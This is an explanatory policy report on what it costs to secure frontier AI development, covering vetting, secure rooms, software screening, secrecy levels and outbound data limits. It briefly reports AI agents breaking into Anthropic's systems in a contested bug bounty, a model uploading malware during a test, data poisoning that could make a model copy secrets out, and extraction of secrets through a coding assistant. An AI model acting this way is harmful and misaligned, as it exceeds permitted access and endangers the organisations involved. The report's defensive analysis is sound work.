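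On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, but dropped the idea after industry objected.

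The legal basis for such restrictions is older than AI. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Chipmakers, defence contractors and universities manage this with technology control plans, written procedures that say who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security proposes that AI developers do the same and match the depth of vetting to a person's access:

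- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also answer questions about travel, contacts and business ties in certain countries.
- The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

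The plan would also have to require logs of employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because an AI model can produce controlled information on request. In other industries, logging who opened which file is enough.

The main argument for such plans is that excluding foreign researchers would drive them to competitors, especially in China, which actively recruits them. Researchers who leave take a lot of knowledge with them, so a ban meant to prevent leaks could cause some. The plans also affect fewer people than a ban would, since most employees never need controlled information.

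China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers, but its nationals don't qualify for the licence exceptions that cover partner countries. The developer has to apply for a separate licence for each person and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so the developer might have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests.

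Vetting by conduct may also come close to vetting by nationality. The military export rules list continuing contact with nationals of a country of concern as a warning sign, and a researcher who phones her parents in China has such contact. An experienced reviewer can use judgement, but a small firm may not have one and may prefer to reject her. A plan also would not have protected Anthropic's staff in June, because that order covered all foreign persons.

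If a state facility admitted only citizens, foreign engineers could write code outside and have cleared colleagues run it, but this would slow repairs when a training run fails.

### How much of this grows with headcount?

Investigations, interviews, rescreenings and licence applications all grow with the number of people. The insider programme has a fixed core, because someone has to write the rules, handle employment and export law, run the monitoring system and investigate alerts. Suppose the smallest workable team has three analysts and one full-time person for each of the five functions that the SL5 standard would have the programme coordinate, all at $500,000 a year:

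| | Firm of 200 | Firm of 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top Secret investigation for everyone, once | $1.2 million | $29.5 million |
| Per employee | $5,890 | $5,890 |
| Team of eight, every year | $4 million | $4 million |
| Per employee | $20,000 | $800 |

A firm of 5,000 would need a larger team, but even with 80 people on it, the firm would spend $8,000 per employee, less than half of what the small firm spends. A small firm might get by with part-time staff and outside lawyers, though an analyst who works two days a week can't respond to an alert on the other days.

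The worked example's figure of $50,000 a year per employee now looks rather high, at least for investigations. A Top Secret investigation costs only 12% of that, and the firm doesn't need one for every employee every year. But private vetting may cost more than the government's, and escorts, close monitoring and delays add further costs. If the true figure were $10,000, both firms would spend less, but fixed costs would make up a larger share of their spending, so the small firm would pay 13 times as much per head for security as the large one instead of 5 times as much.

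### Does losing one expert hurt a small team more?

Developers also lose the work of staff who fail vetting or refuse to undergo it, and this loss doesn't appear in a security budget. If 5% of staff drop out, a firm of 200 loses 10 people and a firm of 5,000 loses 250, but the smaller firm is more likely to lose the only person who can do a particular job.

Suppose training a model requires ten specialisms, such as keeping a long run stable or preparing the data. A small firm has one expert in each, and a large firm has three. If each expert has an independent 5% chance of dropping out, the small firm has a 40% chance of losing at least one specialism completely, compared with about 0.1% for the large firm.

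If a citizenship rule excluded each expert with a probability of 50%, the small firm would almost certainly lose at least one specialism, and the large firm would have a 74% chance of losing one. Strict rules on foreign staff could therefore severely damage large developers too, whereas occasional refusals mainly hurt small ones.

These percentages are only illustrative, and nobody has published refusal rates for AI developers. A new firm can also reduce the risk by recruiting people likely to pass, while an established firm has to vet people it already depends on. Delay is harder for the small firm to avoid. A large developer can give a new specialist other work for eight months and have a colleague fill in, but a firm with only one such specialist may have to postpone the training run.

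## Would researchers' offices and computers still need protection?

A vetted researcher at a tenant might spend the morning changing the training code with help from an AI assistant, test the change on a small model, and send it to the state's site for the main run. In the afternoon she reads the results and discusses them with colleagues. The table shows how the draft SL5 standard would apply to each part of her day, assuming that the firm wants to protect its code as well as its weights.

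| Step | Needs a link to the training site? | Where it would happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading papers, finding software packages | No | Ordinary computer, outside the secure network |
| Writing training code | Only to send it | Secure room |
| Asking the firm's best model for help | Yes, if the model runs there | Secure room |
| Testing on a small model | No, if the firm has its own chips | Secure network, outside the weight enclave |
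| Starting the main run | Yes | Weight enclave, after tests and a signature |
| Reading results | Yes | Secure room |
| Messages about the results | No | Secure room |
| Video calls | No | Ordinary office |

Few of these steps need the state's chips, but she would spend most of the day in a secure room.

### A secure network that reaches into the office

The isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues designed can connect several buildings, including remote offices. Traffic between buildings passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

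The weight enclaves are inside this network, and each has to be in a single building. Protected models are trained, run, fine-tuned and studied internally there. A hardware limit on outgoing data makes copying the weights out too slow to be practical. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, so researchers can't try out code interactively as they would on an ordinary research cluster. The rest of the network is less strict. AI models can run experiments there with code that no human has fully reviewed, as long as the experiments stay on confined machines with few privileges.

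Thiergart and colleagues require every computer with a network path to protected information, even in a remote office, to be in a "Red Zone", a secure room built to the US government's rules for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproof shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio signals, and a separate power supply stops spies from working out what the computers are doing from the electricity they use. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers.

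A firm that worries only about theft of its weights and encryption keys could follow fewer of these rules than one that also fears sabotage or theft of its methods. Either way, the firm has to build and run secure rooms at its own office or move its researchers to the training site. A site like the one at Paducah is far from the main centres of AI research, so a small firm that moves its researchers there could lose a specialist it can't replace.

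### What do secure rooms cost?

Public prices for secure rooms vary a lot. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), a guide from the advisory firm Plante Moran, puts large rooms at about $500 per square foot and says smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. Roeder (2026), in *What are SCIFs and why is construction booming in Northern Virginia?*, reports minimums of $1.5 million.

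An old cost model from the US Army Corps of Engineers is more detailed. USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) takes the price of ordinary office space and adds percentages for floor area, threat and shielding. The guidance expired in 2014, but its ratios are still informative. For rooms in the United States, they give these extra costs on top of the ordinary building:

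| Floor area | Low or medium threat, no shielding | Highest threat, shielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5,000 sq ft | 200% | 320% |
| 5,000 to 50,000 sq ft | 170% | 290% |
| Over 50,000 sq ft | 150% | 270% |

Shielding and threat level affect the cost per square foot more than room size does. With shielding, the total cost per square foot is about 14% higher for the smallest rooms than for the largest, although the real difference may be bigger because the price of the ordinary building also depends on its size.

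In USACE's worked example, a 7,500-square-foot room without shielding costs $3.2 million more than ordinary space. More than half of the extra money pays for security administration, which includes watching the builders. With shielding and the highest threat rating, the extra would be about $5.5 million, and the whole room would cost about $980 per square foot in 2012 prices. An SL5 room would probably cost more today. A city office may also need stronger walls. According to Adamo Security, a secure-construction company, walls need extra hardening if the public can reach the perimeter without an escort.

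Suppose 100 people at the firm of 200 and 500 people at the firm of 5,000 work on the secure network, and each needs 100 square feet. If construction costs the small firm $1,000 per square foot and the large one $500, the small firm pays $10 million and the large one $25 million, or $1 million and $2.5 million a year over ten years. Even if these prices doubled, construction would be a minor part of the small firm's $60 million security bill in the worked example.

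Staffing the rooms could cost more than building them, because most researchers would need an escort. If one custodian can watch ten researchers, the small firm needs ten custodians on duty for its 100 researchers, which costs $5 million a year at $500,000 per custodian. It could instead vet all its researchers to the highest level, but then all 100 could enter the rooms unescorted.

Secure rooms also take a long time to approve. Plante Moran says accreditation usually takes 6 to 18 months, on top of planning and construction. An official from a government agency reviews the design, inspects the room, and tests whether sound or electronic signals escape. Guidance from NAVFAC, the US Navy's construction command, requires the official to approve a security plan before the builder gets the contract (*SCIF and SAPF Construction*, 2022). The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach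 SL5 within six months of deciding to. If the rooms needed government accreditation, companies would have to build them well before that decision.

Thiergart and colleagues would avoid the wait by letting the firm's own chief security officer accredit its rooms, but they leave open whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A foreign state could exploit a badly built room in a tenant's office, so a government host would have good reason to send its own inspectors. The rules are also changing. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop lists an SL5 Task Force presentation on "AI705", a set of additions to the SCIF rules for AI work areas.

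### How would outside software get in?

AI researchers rely heavily on open-source packages, free software that other people wrote, and those packages often depend on others. A researcher on the secure network can't download one directly. Under the standard, everything from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it there, and people review at least a sample of what the tools flag. The screening covers training data, prompts, images and configuration files as well as code, because a model may read any of these and an attacker can plant material in them that changes how the model behaves. Any code meant for an enclave then goes through the tests and signing.

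A recent accident shows why packages need checking. During a security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model uploaded malware to a public download platform because a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet. GovTech reports that the package was available for only about an hour, but 15 systems downloaded it. A tenant that waited a few days before accepting any new package would probably have avoided this one. But waiting delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to decide which updates can't wait.

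Thiergart and colleagues consider current screening methods inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They recommend that firms record which version of the screening tools checked each item, so that the item can be rescanned when the tools improve. A tenant would therefore pay to check some items more than once. It could write its own replacements for outside packages, but this takes engineers away from research, and bugs tend to last longer in software with few users.

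Checking software is mostly a fixed cost for each firm, because a package needs the same inspection whether 100 or 500 researchers use it. If both firms needed a ten-person team for this work, costing $5 million a year, the team would cost $25,000 per employee at the small firm and $1,000 at the large one.

### The Cathedral intrusion

A tenant also has computers that have nothing to do with training. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral, founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. The agents were working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, the agents got in within 12 hours through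 flaws in third-party software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales.

The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic said the systems they entered also held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, users' conversations with its Claude models, its source code and its model weights remained safe.

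The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral's draft report describes a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. The Washington Post quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic had cut off access the same day (cited in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

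Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools and Anthropic was weeks away from its stock market listing. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that connecting third-party applications creates risks for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

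A guarded training site would not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents went through sales, personnel and IT systems that such a site wouldn't contain. The incident isn't evidence that Cathedral could have stolen the weights. Still, messages about unreleased models may reveal how the company builds them, and salary records could help a foreign recruiter decide whom to approach. Research messages would stay inside the SL5 network, so the firm would need two chat systems, and employees would have to use the right one for each message. Payroll and sales would stay on ordinary business software.

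Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the third-party tools. A small tenant would probably buy similar tools and have fewer people to monitor them. It would still benefit when a supplier fixed a flaw for all its customers, perhaps because a larger customer had noticed the problem. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix. A small tenant with no alternative system might find that harder.

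Offices are also vulnerable to simpler kinds of spying. In the same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The employee has pleaded not guilty.

### How much slower would research be?

Working on an isolated network slows researchers down. A researcher who finds a bug in code for an enclave has to wait for tests and a signature before she can try a fix. She has to leave the room to search the web or join a video call, and if the firm divides its secrets into compartments, she can discuss her results with fewer colleagues.

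A researcher may also lose her AI assistant, which could hurt small developers most. A large developer can run its own best model inside the secure network. A small developer that writes code with another company's model over the internet would have to stop using it, unless that company agreed to install a copy on the secure network. The small developer could instead use a model whose weights anyone can download, but it would have to screen the model first and might get worse code.

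No one seems to have published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow AI research. Karnofsky's warning about a pause at Anthropic concerns the effort of building the protection, so it gives little indication of how fast people could work once it was in place. The slowdown would also depend on the work, since researchers studying the internals of a protected model would face the restrictions all day, while those testing small models outside the enclaves might hardly notice them.

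If researchers on the secure network lost 10% of their output, the small firm would waste $5 million a year in pay and overheads, and the large firm $25 million. A year's work would take more than 13 months. The delay would matter less if every frontier developer had to follow the same rules, but a tenant whose rivals worked on ordinary networks would fall behind.

Idle chips could cost a small firm more than idle staff. The $500 million training bill in the earlier example comes to about $57,000 an hour. Suppose faults requiring new code stop the run 100 times a year, and testing and signing the code adds two hours each time. The firm then loses $11.4 million in computing a year, whether it has 200 employees or 5,000. It could reduce the loss by using the chips for other approved work during those hours.

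AI could make the delays shorter or longer. Automated reviewers can check code at any hour, but AI agents write code much faster than people can review it. Thiergart and colleagues ease this problem by letting agents experiment outside the enclaves before anyone fully reviews their code. Experiments that need direct access to the weights would still have to wait for full review.

### Could the host take over the office too?

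A tenant could avoid some of these costs by using remote terminals, which display a distant computer's screen and do almost no computing themselves. The code would stay on the host's machines, and the host could maintain them, record what users do and offer a library of checked software. But Thiergart and colleagues count a terminal as an access point to the secure network, so it would still need a secure room. Otherwise, a visitor with a phone could photograph the screen. A tenant aiming for SL3 might accept this risk and save the cost of the room.

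Desks at the facility would save tenants more. The host would build the rooms and supply the escorts, and several tenants could share them. The host could also set up smaller rooms near the tenants' offices. The Pentagon plans to produce about 50 mobile secure rooms to help defence companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*). Nooks, which offers secure rooms as a service, announced a four-year contract with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit in September 2026 to expand nationwide (Nooks, 2026). Both programmes are for classified work, so an AI developer that does no classified work would need a new arrangement.

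The table puts this section's illustrative figures together:

| Yearly cost per employee | Firm of 200 | Firm of 5,000 | Could the host take it over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building secure rooms | $5,000 | $500 | Yes, with desks at its site |
| Escorts | $25,000 | $5,000 | Yes, at its site |
| Checking outside software | $25,000 | $1,000 | Mostly |
| Idle chips | $57,000 | $2,300 | Partly, by approving code faster |
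| Slower researchers | $25,000 | $5,000 | Mostly not |

If the host took over the first three costs completely, the gap between the two firms would fall from about $123,000 per employee to $75,000. Idle chips would account for most of the remaining gap, so a small tenant might gain more from having its code approved in minutes than from free desks. The facility would need enough reviewers to approve urgent repairs at night, which is easier to justify with ten tenants than with one.

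Giving researchers desks at the site would not protect the sales and personnel systems that Cathedral entered. The tenant would still have to secure those systems itself, including the software it buys from other companies.

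## Can a state facility keep a developer's methods secret?

A researcher who leaves a secure room still knows how her firm trains its models. Much of that knowledge is public, but some of it may be algorithmic insights, meaning know-how that rivals lack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for model architectures and for methods of cleaning training data, improving a model after its main training, and running it cheaply. The term excludes raw data and anything already public.

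One of the study's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has been public for years. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns from their choices to score new answers, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that score well. A spy who had learned this technique before its publication could have used it on every language model they trained afterwards, although they would not have gained a model to run.

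Better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a third of its rival's computing power could match the rival if its methods were almost 13 months ahead. If the rival then learned those methods, it would regain its threefold advantage.

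Methods can also be far smaller than weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The RAND team's notes on the experts' views describe an insight as something a person might explain in a 30-minute call, which is about 4,500 words, or 27 kilobytes of text. If the hardware at a state facility limited outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, the weights would take almost three years to leave and the text just over two seconds.

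Some methods are harder to steal, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But the study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

All this supports the argument that, of the security costs left with developers, keeping methods secret is the one state hosting is least suited to cover. The facility helps only a little, because a thief can work out some methods from the weights. The argument seems right about where the secrets are, but the remaining cost could still be small, depending on how much secrecy a developer needs.

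### RAND's expert study

Experts in the study first used worksheets to rate how feasible various attacks were and how well defences would work. A two-day workshop followed in San Francisco in May 2025. Of the 20 participants, ten attended in person and ten contributed at other times. The RAND team also held eight 45-minute interviews. It compared the experts' ratings of attacks with their ratings of defences, and used the gaps to adjust its security levels.

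The result is a list of 44 attack routes, of which 38 come from RAND's 2024 study of weights. The other six are:

- drawing secrets out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation
- learning them from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less protected place.

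The experts consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, meaning spying through people. They worried about paid informants, planted job applicants, and employees who let something slip at a conference or a party. They thought even an amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems, but that tampering with hardware before delivery would be much harder for anyone without substantial resources.

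The study also cites 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, in which friendly hackers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The information was ordinary business secrets, and a training method may be harder to recognise on a screen.

The panel had only twenty people, so the choice of experts may have influenced the findings. Three specialised in human intelligence attacks, but RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge threats than how much the defences would slow researchers. The ratings are also hard to interpret. The study reports feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5, but according to its methods chapter, the experts made yes-or-no judgements, which the team combined and converted to this scale. A high score may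 therefore mean that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that they thought it was easy.

These are judgements, not measurements of how often thieves have used each route against AI developers. The study takes most of its real cases from outside AI, and it doesn't estimate the cost of the defences or the damage from a theft.

The experts disagreed most about the strictest measures. Some from cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against state attackers. Both groups largely accepted that these measures would be costly, but they disagreed about whether a firm's secrets justified the cost.

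### Five levels of secrecy

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attackers as SL1 to SL5. Each ISL includes the measures from the levels below it and the measures for protecting weights at the matching SL. The levels differ mainly in how strictly the firm divides its secrets into compartments, which are sets of information open only to named people who need them.

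| Level | Who may know a secret | Other measures that RAND adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | No special limits | Confidentiality agreements that cover methods, intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Teams that need it, at their managers' discretion | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures |
| ISL3 | People on the list for a formal compartment | No personal devices for research, behaviour monitoring, spot checks |
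| ISL4 | As ISL3, but nobody can open the most sensitive material alone | Travel approval, publication review, reporting of relationships, searches on leaving |
| ISL5 | Cleared staff, each working in only one top compartment | No remote work, stricter travel limits, possibly on-site living quarters |

At ISL3, each compartment has a code name, and the list of what the names refer to is secret. The firm logs information that moves between compartments and looks for unusual patterns. At ISL4, every compartment has its own encryption keys, so a thief who obtains one set can't read the rest. The firm can also give different people slightly different versions of a training recipe, so it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Staff in powerful roles must take holidays, because a stand-in may notice misuse that the usual person has hidden.

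ISL5 bars employees from discussing protected methods outside approved areas, even in personal conversation. The firm may forbid some trips and require staff to live at or next to the site. Moving someone to another top compartment requires a formal review and perhaps a waiting period.

The study finds ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden, and many frontier developers may already meet them. ISL3 brings noticeable restrictions, though defence contractors and similar firms already work under them. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how the whole organisation works, and some preparations take years.

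RAND doesn't say which level a firm should choose. It gives the example of a firm that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights than its methods, so it protects the weights at level 4 and the methods only at level 2.

### Could a small tenant stop at ISL2?

If ISL2 were enough, state hosting would leave the tenant paying little more than it already does for ordinary good security. That assumption is reasonable for a developer that relies on published methods, and may be reasonable for one whose secrets quickly become outdated. At the historical rate, a method that cuts the computing needed by 20% is worth less than three months of average progress, so years of preparation to protect that one method would make no sense. A firm that keeps producing such methods has more reason to prepare.

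But RAND designed ISL2 to stop attackers like a skilled hacker who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on an operation. RAND's full programme against insiders starts at ISL3. ISL2 includes training and exit procedures, which should prevent some careless leaks, but it leaves much of the risk that worried the experts most. Guarding the weights more strictly could also make the methods a more attractive target.

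The choice depends partly on who the likely thief is. A stolen method is useful only to someone with chips, data and engineers, so a criminal gang would usually prefer the weights, unless it had a buyer for the method. A state with its own AI industry but too few chips could benefit greatly from better methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models reportedly competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing. They attribute this partly to better algorithms. DeepSeek is an example of how much good methods help a developer with limited computing, but it isn't an example of methods being stolen.

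A small developer that hopes to beat larger rivals with better ideas therefore has the strongest reason to go beyond ISL2. ISL3 seems a more realistic target for it than ISL5. Much of the extra cost would go to the insider-threat team, which the firm needs anyway to protect its weights.

### Compartments in a team of 50

One natural advantage of small firms is that fewer people know each secret. Suppose a developer divides its methods into five equal compartments. In a team of 50, each person works in two compartments, while in a firm of 5,000 each person works in one. The last row uses Dean's assumption that 0.5% of people with privileged access are leaking.

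| | Team of 50 | Firm of 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in each compartment | 20 | 1,000 |
| Share of all secrets that one leaker knows | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one leaker in a given compartment | 10% | 99% |

Each leaker in the small team can reveal twice as much as one in the large firm, but any given secret is much safer in the small team. If the large firm divided its methods more finely, into 50 compartments of 100 people, the chance of a leaker in a given compartment would fall to 39%, and each leaker would know only 2% of the secrets. Compartments can therefore make up for the firm's size, though a team of 50 gets much of the same benefit without them.

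Strict compartments would also cost the small team more per person. If it needs 20 narrow specialisms that each take half of someone's time, ten people can cover two each. Keeping all 20 in separate compartments under the ISL5 rule would require 20 people. At $500,000 each, the extra ten would cost $5 million a year, or $100,000 for each of the original 50 employees. A firm of 5,000 probably has enough work for a full-time specialist in every area.

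The ISL4 rules also set a minimum size for a compartment. Opening the most sensitive material takes two people, and covering for holidays takes at least one more. A team of 50 could therefore staff at most 16 such compartments unless some people worked in several.

A small team would also lose more of its useful conversations. Fifty people form 1,225 possible pairs. If the firm split them into five sealed groups of ten, only 225 pairs could still discuss their methods, a loss of 82%. A firm of 5,000 split into five groups would lose 80%, but most of those pairs would never have talked anyway. The small firm could reduce the loss by using only two or three groups, but each leaker would then know more.

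AI assistants make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can read all the firm's code may suggest a secret technique to someone outside the relevant compartment. Outsiders may be able to exploit an assistant too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite researchers who showed in 2025 that attackers could extract source code and passwords from private projects through GitHub's Copilot Chat. A firm could run a separate assistant for each compartment, but each one would have access to less of the code and might give worse help.

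### Limits on travel and publication

From ISL4, the firm reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on its secrets, and staff need approval for travel abroad. The number of papers and trips grows with headcount, so most of this work does too. But a reviewer has to know which details are secret, so in a team of 50 the reviewer is probably a senior researcher who has to put other work aside.

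The effect on recruitment may matter more. Well-known developers can attract researchers with their reputation and high pay, but a new firm may depend on papers and conference talks to show that its work is interesting. Candidates who want to build a public record may turn it down if it can't let them publish. If the average employee costs $500,000 a year, paying all 50 people 10% more to compensate would cost $2.5 million a year.

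State hosting wouldn't remove the limits on what researchers can say. The government might even make them a condition of using its facility, because a researcher who talks too freely can reveal details of the facility as well as the model.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Even with good compartments, a firm's leaders need to know what is going on in several of them, so the rooms where they meet are valuable targets. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in one of these rooms. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story. On 9 October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging the room, and the company dismissed him.

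The criminal complaint alleges that cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. It also alleges that he used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI then installed one, and the FBI says the new camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television.

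The engineer has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted any recordings for.

Prosecutors pointed to alleged links with the Saudi government, but the judge released the former OpenAI engineer on $1 million bail in November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*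 (2026). The trial is due to begin in January 2027.

Whatever the court decides, a recorder in such a room could capture discussion of methods from several compartments without anyone accessing the model weights. A state training facility would not have prevented this, because the room was in the company's own offices.

Some defences against hidden recorders are cheap. Having one employee spend half a day a week searching the rooms where leaders meet would cost about $50,000 a year, or $1,000 per head in a team of 50. Cameras at the door would also help. The radio sensors that RAND recommends at ISL4 might miss a device that only saves sound to a memory card, so they can't replace a physical search.

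Moving the meetings into a government building would make bugging harder, but not impossible. RAND's examples include a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. It hid a listening device, which American intelligence didn't discover until 1952.

### Could hosting create new leaks?

The argument that the state can't help with methods is weakest at ISL4 and ISL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a firm might need government help to reach those levels, because they require isolated, shielded buildings and vetting to government standards. A host could provide much of this. The host would find it much harder to decide which researchers need to share an idea, or to notice that someone is about to reveal one in conversation. The tenant's managers would still have to do that.

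Hosting could also expose methods to new people. If the host checks tenants' code before it enters the weight enclave, its reviewers will learn how every tenant trains its models, and a spy among them could collect several companies' secrets. Engineers from rival tenants might also share corridors and a canteen, where they could overhear each other.

The host could give each tenant its own reviewers, but this would remove most of the savings from sharing them. Keeping two reviewers on duty around the clock takes about ten full-time people, or $5 million a year. Ten tenants sharing that team would each pay $500,000, while a tenant with its own team would pay the full $5 million, which is $100,000 per employee for a developer with 50 employees and $1,000 for one with 5,000. AI reviewers would make separation cheaper, because the host could run a separate copy of the reviewing model for each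 tenant, with no access to other tenants' code, and call in a person only when the model finds a problem.

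## What does it cost to protect a model once customers use it?

A government facility can guard a model during training, but the developer earns its money by letting customers use the finished model. Every site that runs the model for them needs a copy of the weights, so if the facility only trains models, the weights may leave it on the day of release.

Developers usually use a new model themselves before they sell it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a model spends six weeks in internal use and then a year on sale, copies are outside the guarded site for about 90% of that time. A thief might wait for the release, since Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no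 easier for outsiders to steal than a publicly served one, and possibly harder.

Hosting would protect a model for longer if the developer never released it. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may hold back models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. A small tenant would probably find it harder to afford holding a model back, since it needs sales to pay for its next training run.

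### RAND's five settings at SL5

RAND would protect the weights in two different ways at SL5, depending on the setting:

| Setting | What happens there | Where the weights would be at SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The developer creates the weights | Completely isolated network |
| Research | Staff fine-tune or study large trained models | Isolated network, at least for work that needs direct access to the weights |
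| Internal use | Staff use the model in their own work | Special hardware modules |
| Public service | Customers send requests and may fine-tune the model | Special hardware modules |
| Customers' premises | Another organisation runs the model | Special hardware modules |

Banks and internet companies already keep cryptographic keys in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules. RAND suggests building a version that holds a whole model. Staff would load the weights into the module inside the isolated network, and no other storage device containing them could leave that network. The module could run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights.

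In 2024 RAND knew of no such device and listed unsolved design problems, such as how to copy weights to more modules when demand rises. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked designing and building one among the ten most important tasks in AI security.

Both settings that bring in revenue from customers therefore depend on hardware that nobody is known to have built. The isolated network in the draft SL5 standard covers internal use without that hardware, but it can't serve the public. RAND's 2026 design for inference sites limits connectivity.

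### How much would an outbound data limit help?

Model weights are much larger than the answers a model sends to customers, so a developer can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves the building. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 93 days to send over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second.

A popular service needs a faster connection. Models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. If a service sends out a million tokens a second at 4 bytes each, it needs 32 megabits per second, enough to carry out a terabyte in under three days. The table compares such services with RAND's suggested limits, for a model of one terabyte:

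| Limit or service | Tokens per second it could carry | Time for the weights to leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL3, researchers running their own code: 1% of the weights a year | 80 | 100 years |
| SL4, all connections: 5% of the weights a year | 400 | 20 years |
| SL5, isolated network: 50 gigabytes a month | 4,800 | 20 months |
| 1 megabit per second | 31,000 | 93 days |
| Small service, 3.2 megabits per second | 100,000 | 29 days |
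| Large service, 32 megabits per second | 1,000,000 | 2.9 days |

The SL5 limit looks weaker than the SL4 one because RAND gives it as a fixed amount, but that amount would be a smaller share of a larger model. Several people also have to approve everything that leaves the isolated network.

RAND's SL3 limit wouldn't restrict public service, because it applies to researchers who run their own code on the weights, and customers can use a simple interface that accepts and returns text. At SL4 the limit covers every connection to a protected copy of the weights. Each copy could then serve about eight users at 50 tokens a second each, so the large service would need about 2,500 separately protected copies. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, but any limit loose enough for mass service would be far looser than 5% a year.

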